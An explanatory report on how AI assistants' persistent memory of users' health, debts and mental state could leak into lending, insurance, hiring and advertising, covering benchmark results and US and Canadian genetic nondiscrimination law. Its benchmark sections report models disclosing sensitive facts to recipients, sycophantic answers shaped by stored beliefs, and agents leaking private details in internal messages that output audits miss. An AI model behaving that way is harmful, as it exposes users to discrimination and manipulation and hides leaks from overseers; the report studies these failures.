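# Keeping what AI agents learn about people's vulnerabilities out of credit, insurance, hiring and persuasion

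## What persistent agents know about their users, and what a firewall would restrict

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now keep information about their users and draw on it in later conversations. An assistant that does this while acting for a user over many sessions is a persistent agent, and its memory is the stored text, summaries and records it can consult. People tell these assistants a great deal. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), and more than 200 million a month ask it about money, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026).

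Some of what users tell a persistent agent would interest a lender, an insurer, an employer or an advertiser. Vulnerability information is any fact or inference about a person that another party could use to refuse, overcharge, pressure or manipulate them. A firewall is a legal or technical barrier that stops information gathered for one purpose from affecting decisions made for another. These decisions belong to different domains, such as lending, life insurance, hiring and advertising. Each domain has its own purpose and rules, so a fact that is appropriate to use in one may be inappropriate in another.

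Ruth, an invented user, is 36 and works in the accounts department of a building firm. Over a year she tells her assistant that her father has Huntington's disease and she has not taken the genetic test for it, that she has panic attacks, and that she owes $11,000 after a winter of online betting. Huntington's is a fatal brain disorder, and each child of an affected parent has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. The assistant helps her with all of these problems. Then she asks it to help her apply for a loan, buy life insurance, write a job application and do some shopping.

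### How agent memory works

A language model does not change while Ruth talks to it. It produces each reply from the text in front of it, and when the conversation ends that text is gone unless separate software, called memory, has kept it. In the simplest design, memory writes short notes ("User's father has Huntington's disease") and pastes them in front of every new conversation. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, write this as y ~ M(m · t), where the model M receives the memories m joined to the task t and generates the reply y. The expression does not tie a note to the topic it came from. If the note about her father is in m when t is a cover letter, the model reads it before writing the letter, and only the model's judgement keeps it out.

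The other common design is search. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a tool that searches past conversations and brings relevant passages into the new one. Google's system searches more widely, including a user's emails and photos. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that this material can exceed, by orders of magnitude, the million tokens (word fragments) that Gemini 3 can read at once, so the software selects what seems relevant and adds it to the model's working text. Search puts fewer facts in front of the model for any one task, but it doesn't keep the domains apart. It can bring up a father's illness when the user is filling in a life insurance form, because the illness is relevant to the form.

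Users decide little of what goes into an agent's memory. ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, at first relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats without being asked, and in June 2026 it rebuilt the feature around that process. Even the older system relied less on instructions than OpenAI's description suggests. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under European law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories unasked, and only 4% followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "note that".

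OpenAI's policy at the time was not to store sensitive information unless the user requested it, yet 35% of participants had something about their health in memory. That figure is approximate because Dash and colleagues classified the entries with a model, which agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on the legal categories of personal data. About half of all entries described a state of mind. One recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions, and another recorded that the user had been feeling lonely.

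Removing a fact also takes some effort. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that the summary a user can inspect may leave things out.

### Stated, inferred and connected information

The facts Ruth states explicitly are the easiest to trace. Dash and colleagues had a model grade how well each memory followed from the user's own messages. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, the system recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference turns a question about a racing heart before meetings into a record that Ruth has an anxiety disorder, and her father's diagnosis into a 50% chance that she carries the gene.

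An inference can hurt Ruth even if it is wrong. Venkatachary's list of known faults in Google's system includes a tendency to mistake a relative's interests for the user's, for instance after the user buys concert tickets for a brother. If Ruth has a joint bank account, an agent could likewise mistake someone else's betting habit for hers.

Connected accounts supply facts that Ruth never put into words. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes links to the user's bank transactions through the data company Plaid, and to their credit report through the credit bureau Experian. It also describes "financial memories" for things that bank records don't explain, such as a loan from the user's parents. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* covers medical records, data from wearable devices and family history that the user can enter. Ruth's assistant could therefore hold her payments to betting sites, the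 credit score that followed and her own account of how it happened.

Providers already restrict how some of this information is used, but they also change those restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* presented the health feature as a separate space at its launch in January 2026. By November, users could draw on their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT, and conversations about those records could create general memories, unless the user manually set up a sealed project. By contrast, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics to memory unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. However, the conversation itself stays in Ruth's history, where Claude's search tool can find it. Anthropic also does not name debt among its sensitive topics, although Claude is designed to keep any chat that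 has used a linked bank account out of both memory and search.

### Contextual integrity

A firewall that only blocked a list of secret topics would work poorly, because Ruth needs to tell the lender about debts that she would never mention to an employer. The usual alternative comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) tied privacy to the norms of the setting in which information moves. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of her theory, calls it a dominant theory of privacy, and perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

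Privacy in this theory is appropriate flow, which is a different thing from secrecy. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income has lost no privacy, since both expect it. A friend who repeats the details of someone's troubled marriage has violated it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, specifies each norm by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality, consent or legal compulsion. A change in any one of them makes a different flow, which needs its own justification, as *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) spells out for conversations with AI. Here is the same fact about Ruth's father in three flows:

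| Parameter | Ruth asks about the disease | Life insurance application | Job application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ruth | Her agent, on her behalf | Her agent, on her behalf |
| Recipient | The assistant's provider | An insurer | An employer |
| Subject | Her father, and Ruth by implication | The same | The same |
| Type of information | Family medical history | The same | The same |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to get help | In answer to a question on the form | Volunteered, with no question asked |

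The assistant is meant for conversations like the one about the disease. Letting that information flow into the job application is a clear breach. Whether it may flow to the insurer depends on whether the insurer is allowed to ask the question, which varies by place. If the insurer is allowed to ask, Ruth has to answer truthfully, even if her assistant has a firewall. All three flows include information about her father, who has never used the assistant.

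Two refinements of the theory matter for agents. First, *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) stresses that a norm must describe people and organisations by the role in which they act. Under the theory, a company that answers Ruth's question about debt and later picks the advertisements she sees is two recipients. Second, Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that cover raw data are enough for what analysts infer from it. Ruth shared her transactions to get a budget. The label "problem gambler", inferred from those transactions, is a new type of information, and her consent to the budget does not obviously cover it.

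The theory is better at describing an information flow than at settling which norm applies in a setting that is only a few years old. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) notes that the theory has come to rely heavily on one parameter, the transmission principle, which has to cover consent, purchase and how the recipient may use the information. For a firewall, permitted use matters most.

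### Acquisition, disclosure and use rules

Lawmakers can restrict information at three points. An acquisition rule bars a party from obtaining it, so an employer may not ask Ruth about her family's medical history. A disclosure rule bars whoever holds it from passing it on, so the assistant's provider may not send it to the employer. A use rule bars a decision-maker from letting the information affect the decision, however it was obtained. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), which covers health insurance and employment, combines all three.

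Anyone can see a forbidden question on an application form, but a ban on asking doesn't cover facts the company already has. Disclosure rules fail when the firm that holds the information also makes the decision. Rules on use cover the most but are the hardest to police, because the violation happens inside a person's reasoning or a statistical model, and Ruth sees only a refusal or a higher price.

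The software applies restrictions at roughly the same three points: acquisition, use and disclosure. Anthropic's default of not saving health topics resembles an acquisition rule, although the model still reads what Ruth types in the conversation. Keeping a sealed project's memories out of other chats is a use rule. OpenAI has a disclosure rule for connected health data. Before ChatGPT acts through another connected service in a way that could reveal the data, OpenAI checks that the sharing matches the user's request.

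### Four routes to harm

Ruth's own agent may unintentionally reveal her vulnerabilities while doing what she asked. If she wants a cover letter that explains four months out of work, the draft may mention her panic attacks. If a lender's form asks for her total debts, the agent may add that they came from betting. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* describes an OpenAI livestream in which ChatGPT drafted a Secret Santa email that revealed everyone's gift to everyone and reminded them all to keep it a surprise. In tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, every model disclosed some personal facts in tasks where they did not belong. This calls for a disclosure rule on the agent, probably a technical one, since a court could easily treat whatever the agent sends as something Ruth volunteered. A ban on asking is little help when the employer never asked, but a use rule still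 protects her because it requires the employer to disregard the fact however it arrived.

The information can also harm Ruth without leaving the provider. Suppose she asks for help choosing a birthday present and sees, beside the suggestions, an offer from a betting site or a high-interest lender, timed for the day before payday. A disclosure rule would not prevent this, because the provider did the matching itself and told the advertiser nothing. An acquisition rule strict enough to prevent it would also stop the assistant from helping with her debt. The remaining option is a use rule, and OpenAI has voluntarily adopted a narrow one. It does not target advertisements with the medical records and device data that users sync through its health feature. The commitment does not mention the memories that ChatGPT can form from a conversation about those records and data.

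Selling credit through the assistant raises the same issue. In May 2026 OpenAI described a future in which a user could get a credit card recommendation, see the estimated odds of approval and complete an application, all inside ChatGPT, with the financial software company Intuit as a partner. OpenAI did not say that a user's debts would determine which card is recommended. But the recommending system would have access to those debts, and a use rule would have to specify how it may use them.

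If the provider sells or shares what it holds, every kind of rule applies to someone. A disclosure rule stops the provider from selling a list of users with gambling debts, an acquisition rule stops a lender from buying it, and a use rule stops the lender from using it to price Ruth's loan. The rules are harder to apply when the data passes through several companies. A data broker may remove the word "gambling" and sell a score, and the lender that buys the score may not know what went into it.

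Finally, the lender, insurer or employer may run the agent that Ruth is talking to. If she tells the chat assistant on a life insurer's website that she wants cover because of her father, she has told the insurer. Because no third party has disclosed anything, the protection has to come from an acquisition rule, on what the insurer's agent may ask and keep, and a use rule, on what may reach underwriting, the assessment of her risk. Work accounts create a less obvious version of the problem. In organisations that use Claude, Anthropic does not let the account's owners view a member's individual memories, but it includes memory entries in the data that an organisation can export. The export also includes incognito chats, which Claude leaves out of both memory and the member's own history. If Ruth opens one on her work account to ask about her panic attacks, her employer can obtain it.

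## How often agents carry personal facts into the wrong task

Ruth's assistant can reveal a fact to an outsider, as it does in the cover letter that mentions her panic attacks. It can also let the fact shape its advice without revealing it, for example by leaving a sales job off a list of openings because of the attacks. Only a rule on how the assistant uses facts covers the second case. Researchers have measured disclosure more often. It is easier to detect, since anyone can check a finished message for a forbidden fact, but a list of jobs doesn't show what the assistant left out.

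### Disclosure to outsiders

Mireshghallah and colleagues designed CIMemories, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), to measure disclosure. They first invented ten users. Software generated a name, age and address for each, and a language model wrote facts around three life events, such as a bankruptcy, a gambling addiction or a promotion. The facts cover nine domains, including finance, health and employment. The average profile has 147 facts, each stored as a one-sentence memory.

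The researchers then wrote 49 tasks by hand. Each is a message to a particular recipient, such as a loan application to a bank officer or an explanation of employment gaps to a potential employer. On average, about 46 of the tasks were usable for each user.

There were too many pairings of facts and tasks for human annotators to label, so GPT-5 labelled them. It played three characters based on Alan Westin's privacy surveys: one who distrusts organisations that ask for data, one who weighs the benefits against the drawbacks, and one who is largely unconcerned. It labelled each pairing ten times in each role, and a fact counted as necessary or inappropriate for a task only if all the answers agreed. On average, 7 facts were necessary for a task and 84 were inappropriate. The scoring ignored the rest as ambiguous.

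In the test, a model is given all of the user's memories and writes each message five times. A separate judge model, DeepSeek-R1, lists the facts that each draft reveals. It counts a fact only if the draft states it in full, so it does not count a hint such as "some health problems last winter".

The benchmark has two scores:

- **Violation@n** is the share of a user's sensitive facts that the model ever reveals where it shouldn't, given n drafts per task. Let R(y, a) be 1 if draft y reveals fact a, and 0 otherwise. For each fact, the score takes the highest R across all drafts of all tasks in which the fact should stay private, then averages over the facts. A single slip therefore counts the same as fifty.
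- **Completeness** is the share of necessary facts that the model includes, averaged over tasks. Without this score, a model that revealed nothing would look perfect.

| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
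| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5's 25% means that a quarter of a user's sensitive facts leaked at least once in roughly 230 drafts, not that a quarter of its messages leaked something. The score also doesn't measure how much harm a leak would do. In one loan application, a model told the bank officer about the user's weight loss, which is mostly harmless. A more harmful leak came in a message about a lease, where a model told the landlord that the state had suspended the user's nursing licence.

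Many of the leaked facts were on the same topic as the task. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a granularity failure, because the model identifies the relevant topic but not which details the recipient needs. A firewall that only separated health data from financial data would not prevent these leaks.

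Asking the model to be careful did not solve the problem. The researchers tried three privacy instructions on GPT-5, the strictest of which allowed only the absolute minimum of information. The stricter instructions reduced violations but also made answers less complete, because the model wrote less. Larger models did better only up to a point. Letting a model reason before answering was more useful, and cut violations with almost no loss of completeness.

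### How small leak rates add up

A persistent agent writes many messages, so a low leak rate per message is less comforting than it sounds. Suppose each message that should omit Ruth's gambling debts has a probability p of mentioning them. The chance that one message keeps the secret is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent messages all keep it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

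1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each message independently has a 2% chance of carrying a personal fact into the wrong task, the chance of this happening at least once in 40 messages is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Cutting the rate to 0.2% per message lowers that chance to about 8%, but it reaches 55% again after 400 messages, or a little over a year at one message a day.

GPT-5's violation rate grew in the same way. With one draft per task, it rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. With five drafts per task, it reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different attempts at the same prompt. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, five drafts would have pushed the rate to about 40%. The lower figure suggests that some facts leak repeatedly while others hardly ever do. For Ruth, how often the debt or the diagnosis leaks matters more than the average over all her memories.

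In a separate experiment on five of the profiles, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested the effect of a growing memory by keeping the number of necessary facts constant and gradually adding inappropriate ones. GPT-5's privacy violations rose steadily, while the completeness of its messages stayed flat.

### Newer models

The models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, ran the benchmark on later models and found much lower violation rates: 2.6% for GPT-5.5, 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini, 9.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are not comparable with those in the table, though some of the improvement may be real. The original labels were not public, so Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 produce new ones, which means GPT-5.5's score partly measures its agreement with itself. GPT-5.5 also included only 46% of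 the facts it had labelled necessary, slightly fewer than Qwen3 8B, a far weaker model, which makes the labels look unreliable.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, November 2026) reports much less reassuring results. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote messages for 729 tasks using five memory systems. Depending on the system, 58% to 72% of the messages revealed at least one forbidden detail. Without memory, only 2.9% did, but only a third of the messages written without memory were useful. Across the five memory systems, the model revealed 35% to 53% of the details it should have withheld, a measure closer to the one used in CIMemories.

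Part of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Goel and colleagues ran the model with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it leak more. Some of the tasks are also faulty. In the dataset they come from, Tamber and colleagues found entries that contradict themselves, such as a hotel booking that lists "250 attendees" both as a fact to share and as a fact to withhold. But they found contradictions in only 37 of the 729 entries, or about 5%, which is too few to explain leaks in more than half of the tasks.

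### Facts that distort the answer

Ruth can also be harmed when no outsider learns anything about her. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how stored facts affect the answers users receive. They gave 18 models a memory averaging ten facts, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the memory contained facts from another domain that were irrelevant to the question, and a model failed if it used them anyway. The researchers call this failure cross-domain leakage, although the information never leaves the conversation.

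Another 200 cases tested for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. In these cases, the memory held a belief or trait of the user, and the question called for a neutral answer. Suppose Ruth's assistant has stored her belief that a better system would win her money back, and she asks how betting odds work. A sycophantic answer would assume she is right about the system. The final 100 cases checked whether models could still use a memory when it was relevant.

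An AI judge graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how badly the memory had distorted it. Each model answered each case three times and failed the case if any answer scored 3 or higher. The median failure rate was 53% for cross-domain leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. Leakage rates varied widely: 4% for GPT-5.2, 18% for Claude Opus 4.5, 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and 91% for a version of Qwen3. GPT-5.2 also had the lowest failure rate on sycophancy, at 59%.

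These rates describe hard cases, so they don't mean that half of Ruth's ordinary questions would go wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that kept rewriting memories and questions until they reliably made a set of test models fail. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute numbers, and six human annotators ranked eight of the models in much the same order as the AI judge did. In a control experiment, the researchers randomly swapped memories between the cross-domain cases, and failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12, which supports the claim that the memories caused the failures.

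A model can have a low leakage rate simply because it makes little use of its memory. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the leakage cases, but it also failed to fully use relevant memories in 53% of the cases that called for them.

PersistBench covers only part of silent influence. Its judge looks for signs of the memory in the answer, so it could easily miss the sales job left off Ruth's list. Finding that omission would require comparing the list with one produced without the memory. The benchmark also doesn't test agents that make decisions about the user for a lender or an employer, where a use rule would matter most.

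### Teams of agents and shared agents

A complex request may pass through several agents before anyone sees a result. Ruth's assistant might ask one agent to research an employer and another to write the letter. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined the messages that pass between such agents. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each with a file of private details. The median file had 29 details, of which the task required 3. A two-agent team carried out each task, using one of five models.

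The final output revealed a forbidden detail in 27.2% of runs, while messages between the agents did so in 68.8%. The gap appeared in every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3% of its outputs and 28% of its internal messages, and GPT-4o in 17% and 77%. In 41.7% of all runs, the agents leaked a detail in their messages to each other but not in the output. An auditor who read only the outputs would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak.

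Most of these are failures to limit sharing, and an outsider may not have seen anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues make the same distinction, and treat an unnecessary internal message as a policy violation that raises the risk of a real breach. How serious the violation is depends on who runs the receiving agent and who can read its logs. If a lender runs the agent that receives Ruth's history, the internal message discloses that history to the lender.

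There are other reasons to be cautious about these percentages. The models are from 2024, and half of the scenarios included a deliberate attack. Attacks seem to have made little difference, since internal messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without one. But a smaller test without attacks in the same paper found rates of only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes this difference to attacks, which its larger sample contradicts. The finding that internal messages leak more than outputs is more reliable than any particular percentage.

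Newer models still make similar mistakes when several people share an agent. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 workplace scenarios in which an agent must gather facts and then make a decision, such as who should take on a task. They told the models to put privacy first. When one agent held everyone's information, GPT-6 Astra gathered 19% of the facts that should have played no part in the decision, and Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 40%. Giving each person a separate agent cut both figures to about 12%, but the agents then missed more of the facts they needed. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, agents with added memory sent each other fewer inappropriate facts, but more information ended up in stores that the wrong colleagues' agents could read.

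PiSAs comes closer than the other benchmarks to testing a use rule. The decision step receives only the facts the agent has gathered, so the score measures how often a forbidden fact reaches the decision, but not whether it changes the outcome. Gupta and colleagues also sorted the forbidden facts by type. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, gathered 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task. It gathered 36% of the private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is unavailable at ten o'clock, and 43% of the facts that looked relevant but that the rules excluded.

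This pattern is a problem for a firewall. An agent that would never mention Ruth's father in a shopping order may still mention his disease in a life insurance application, because it obviously affects how long she might live. These models seem to select information by relevance, and information about vulnerability is often relevant to the decision from which a rule excludes it.

### Who decides what counts as a leak

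All of these tests use invented people. Tamber and colleagues reasonably argue that collecting real conversations of this kind would itself invade people's privacy. But the invented users may be more exposed than most real ones. The 80 real ChatGPT users whose memories Dash and colleagues examined had about 26 entries each, compared with 147 in CIMemories, where every profile also includes three major life events. Violations rise as memory fills up, so the CIMemories results may fit a heavy user several years from now better than a typical user today.

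The labels are a more serious weakness. Tamber and colleagues disagreed with several of those they had regenerated for CIMemories. For a task in which a candidate explains employment gaps to a potential employer, GPT-5.5 had marked a past violation over medication records as necessary to share. For a performance review, it had marked as necessary the fact that the employee had missed no work since becoming sober. Under these labels, an agent would have scored higher on completeness for sharing either fact than for withholding it.

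Labels also make results hard to reproduce. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use CIMemories, partly because many labels were missing from the released data. *It Takes Two* (2026) reported a violation rate of about 26% on CIMemories for a small Qwen3 model before special training, while Tamber and colleagues reported 51% for a model of the same size and family. Some of the difference may be because the two papers used different variants of the model.

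Human judgement is a better standard, though not a precise one. Tamber and colleagues recruited 599 people to compare pairs of messages written by AI agents. Two annotators of the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked. In one of the clearer cases, a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to give a personnel director only the general reason for a colleague's absence, and the model wrote that the colleague was in a safehouse under police protection. Judged with the help of the human annotations, GPT-5.5 leaked in 23% of the test scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41%. The researchers kept only scenarios in which other models had already leaked, so these rates are also for hard cases.

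Even if annotators agreed perfectly, their labels would show only what people consider appropriate, and a legal firewall also has to specify what a recipient may use. Gupta and colleagues based their scenarios on regulations and institutional policies, but those govern matters such as hospital discharge and the assignment of work. The CIMemories labels record what three imagined characters would be willing to share with a loan officer or an employer, regardless of whether the law lets the recipient consider that information.

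## How genetic nondiscrimination statutes build a barrier

The U.S. Congress' *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008*, or GINA, sets rules on what recipients may ask, keep and use when the information about a person's vulnerabilities is genetic. It passed the Senate by 95 votes to 0 and the House by 414 to 1. Title I governs health insurance and Title II governs employment.

Congress passed GINA before there was much genetic discrimination to stop. Roberts (2011), in *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act as an Antidiscrimination Law*, found only three federal cases on the subject before GINA, and no employment cases under state laws that had existed for decades. But more than 90% of Americans were worried about misuse of their genetic information, and some avoided testing because of it. Congress wanted people to take the tests and join medical research without that fear.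 Ruth has a similar reason to withhold things from her assistant if she thinks an employer could learn them.

### What counts as genetic information

Under eCFR's *Definitions specific to GINA*, the current federal regulation, genetic information about Ruth means information about:

- her own genetic tests
- her relatives' genetic tests
- any disease or disorder in her family, known as family medical history
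- genetic services, such as testing or counselling, that she has requested or received, and research involving such services in which she or a relative has taken part
- a fetus that she or a relative is carrying, or an embryo that either of them legally holds.

Ruth hasn't taken the Huntington's test, so family medical history matters most to her. An employer who knows about her father's illness can work out her one-in-two risk without seeing any DNA. Congress explicitly prohibited this use of family history. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title II, quotes a Senate report's warning that family history could serve as "a surrogate for a genetic trait" in its *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2010).

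The definition of family is broad, extending to great-great-grandparents and the children of first cousins. It also includes spouses and adopted children, who may share none of the employee's genes, because an employer might fear that their medical bills would raise its insurance costs.

Employers' groups asked the EEOC to count only relatives' inheritable diseases as genetic information. The EEOC refused, partly because employers and investigators would then have to decide which diseases are inheritable. Even a father's flu therefore counts. This covers more than the law's purpose requires, but it makes the rule easy to apply. Software that labels an agent's memories could also recognise a relative's illness more reliably than it could tell whether the illness has a genetic cause.

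An employer may not act on the knowledge that Ruth has used a genetic service, such as seeing a genetic counsellor, even if it doesn't know what she and the counsellor discussed. Genetic services also include "genetic education", but it is unclear from the regulation whether an evening spent asking an AI assistant about genetics would count.

### Title I: health insurance

Title I bars group health plans, the kind that employers provide, from adjusting a group's premiums based on genetic information. A plan may not require a member or a relative to take a genetic test, and it may request one only for research, under strict conditions. It also may not request, require or buy genetic information for underwriting, which includes decisions about eligibility, premiums and renewal. Similar restrictions apply to health insurance sold to individuals and to Medigap policies, which supplement the public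 Medicare programme.

Insurers sometimes legitimately need a test result, such as to decide whether to pay for a treatment. Title I lets them request it for that purpose, but only the minimum necessary. An insurer's claims department can therefore hold Ruth's result while the law bars its underwriters from using it. An AI provider that helps Ruth with her health and also recommends financial products would need a similar internal division.

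The law can also let an insurer use a fact about one person but forbid it to use the same fact about another. Suppose Ruth and her father work for the same firm and belong to its health plan. Under the 2008 text, the insurer may raise the firm's premium because he is ill, but may not raise it further by treating his illness as evidence about Ruth.

### Title II: the ban on asking or buying

Title II applies to employers with at least 15 employees, as well as to employment agencies, unions and training programmes. It also protects job applicants and former employees. Under the statute (U.S. Code, 2022), an employer may not "request, require, or purchase" genetic information about an employee or a family member. An employer would also violate the law by having a recruitment agency ask instead.

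The EEOC interprets "request" to include eavesdropping to obtain genetic information, searching the internet in a way likely to find it, and asking about a person's health in a way likely to elicit it. An employer that sends an applicant for a medical examination must tell the doctor not to collect family history. The EEOC dropped the phrase "deliberate acquisition" from its draft rule's description of the ban because an employer can violate GINA without specifically intending to obtain genetic information. An employer's AI agent that asked Ruth's assistant for "anything relevant about her health" would probably be making a prohibited request.

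The statute has six exceptions to this ban. Three of them matter most for information held by AI agents.

**Inadvertent receipt.** Congress did not want employers to be sued over what they learn in casual conversation. A manager may overhear that an employee's father is ill, receive an unsolicited email about it, or ask "How's your son feeling today?" and hear the answer. But the manager may not follow up with probing questions, such as whether the employee has taken a test. If an employer lawfully requests medical records and includes a warning not to send genetic information, the regulation treats the receipt of any that arrives anyway as inadvertent.

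An employer's voluntary wellness programme may collect family history if the employee agrees in writing beforehand. Only the employee and the health professionals involved may see identifiable results, and the employer receives only group totals. The employer may not pay employees for their genetic information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisition of genetic information* gives the example of a $150 reward for a health questionnaire whose last 20 questions cover family history. The reward is lawful only if the form makes clear that employees will receive it even if they skip those questions.

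Group totals can still identify someone in a small workplace. The EEOC decided that an employer does not violate GINA if the totals happen to identify someone, but does if it tries to link them to a particular employee.

An exception for public sources lets an employer learn about a relative's illness from a newspaper, a book or an open website. The exception does not cover medical databases, court records or, in most cases, social media profiles that require the owner's permission to view. It also does not cover searches for genetic information, or sources likely to contain it, such as online discussion groups about genetic testing. An employer could therefore break the rule if its AI agent read such a group while researching candidates, even if the employer did not want the information.

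The remaining exceptions cover requests for leave to care for a sick relative, monitoring for genetic damage from toxic substances at work, and quality control in forensic DNA laboratories.

### Why GINA also restricts storage and use

Each exception lets some information through, so GINA also regulates how employers store and disclose it. They must keep written genetic information in confidential medical files, separate from personnel files. They may disclose it only in a few situations, such as to the employee on written request or under a court order that specifically authorises it, and an ordinary subpoena is not enough. If Ruth's current employer knew about her father, it would not be allowed to tell her next employer.

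According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the confidentiality rule does not apply to genetic information that an employer properly obtained from public sources. But employers may not use genetic information to discriminate in hiring, firing, pay or other conditions of work, however they obtained it.

The table shows how the three rules would apply if an employer learned about Ruth's father in different ways.

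| How the employer learns | Ban on acquisition | Duty of confidentiality | Ban on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks on the application form | Violated | Applies | Applies |
| Ruth's assistant volunteers it in a cover letter | Not violated | Applies | Applies |
| A manager happens to read about him in a newspaper | Not violated | Does not apply | Applies |

Only the ban on use applies in every row, but it is also the hardest of the three to enforce. It is much easier to prove that someone asked a forbidden question or put a medical note in a personnel file than to prove that they used the information. The bans on acquisition and disclosure also reduce the number of people who have to disregard the information. An agent that pastes all its memories into every task has no equivalent of the separate file.

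These privacy rules may be more useful than the ban on discrimination. In *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, Areheart and Roberts (2019) concede that GINA may have failed to calm people's fears about genetic testing, but they see it as a blueprint for stopping employers from invading employees' privacy more generally.

### Conditions that have already appeared

GINA protects people from discrimination based on predictions about their health, but not from discrimination based on an illness they already have, even if its cause is genetic. The regulation calls an illness "manifested" once a qualified health professional has diagnosed it, or reasonably could, without relying mainly on genetic information.

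A positive Huntington's test almost guarantees the disease, but the EEOC does not treat the result as the disease itself. If Ruth tested positive, GINA would protect the result. Once she developed symptoms, it would still protect the result and her father's history, but not the symptoms or the diagnosis. Because a disease counts as manifested once a professional *could* diagnose it, her symptoms might be unprotected even before she saw a doctor.

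The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) applies instead if the illness counts as a disability. One commenter warned the EEOC that people whose genetic disease had appeared but did not yet substantially limit them could be protected by neither law. The EEOC replied that it had no authority to extend GINA, and that Congress had already narrowed the gap by broadening the ADA's definition of disability.

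GINA also burdens employers little because it focuses on future illness. The EEOC considered letting employers collect genetic information when they needed it to judge whether someone could do a job. It dropped the idea because neither employers nor the experts it consulted could give an example where a person's current symptoms weren't enough. This reasoning is weaker for much of the information an AI assistant holds. Ruth's debts and panic attacks are current problems, and an employer could more plausibly claim that they affect her work.

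### Neutral practices with unequal effects

GINA also explicitly rules out claims of disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a worker can challenge such a practice on the basis of race or sex, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Under GINA, Ruth would have to show that the employer treated her differently because of her genetic information.

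Suppose a firm rejects applicants who have taken long breaks from work. The rule would disproportionately exclude people who had cared for a parent with Huntington's, many of whom are at risk themselves. If the firm knew nothing about their families and had not adopted the rule to exclude them, these applicants would have no claim under GINA. The same would be true if a hiring model had learned from past data to mark down applicants for career breaks.

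Roberts traces this limit to a choice between two views of discrimination law. Under the anticlassification view, decision-makers should ignore a protected trait. The antisubordination view holds that the law should keep any group from becoming an underclass, so it permits helpful uses of the trait and lets people challenge neutral policies that have unequal results. GINA takes the first approach, so it also bars employers from considering genetic information to accommodate someone. Roberts argues that Congress should amend the law to allow both accommodation and disparate-impact claims. Congress provided for a commission to reconsider disparate-impact claims six years after GINA passed.

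### Canada's broader ban

Canada's *Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2017) covers more decisions than GINA but less information. It prohibits anyone from requiring a genetic test, or disclosure of its results, as a condition of providing goods or services or entering into a contract, so it applies to loans and life insurance, which GINA leaves out. It makes exceptions for health care practitioners and researchers. Violations are crimes, with penalties of up to C$1 million and five years in prison, whereas GINA relies on civil claims and penalties.

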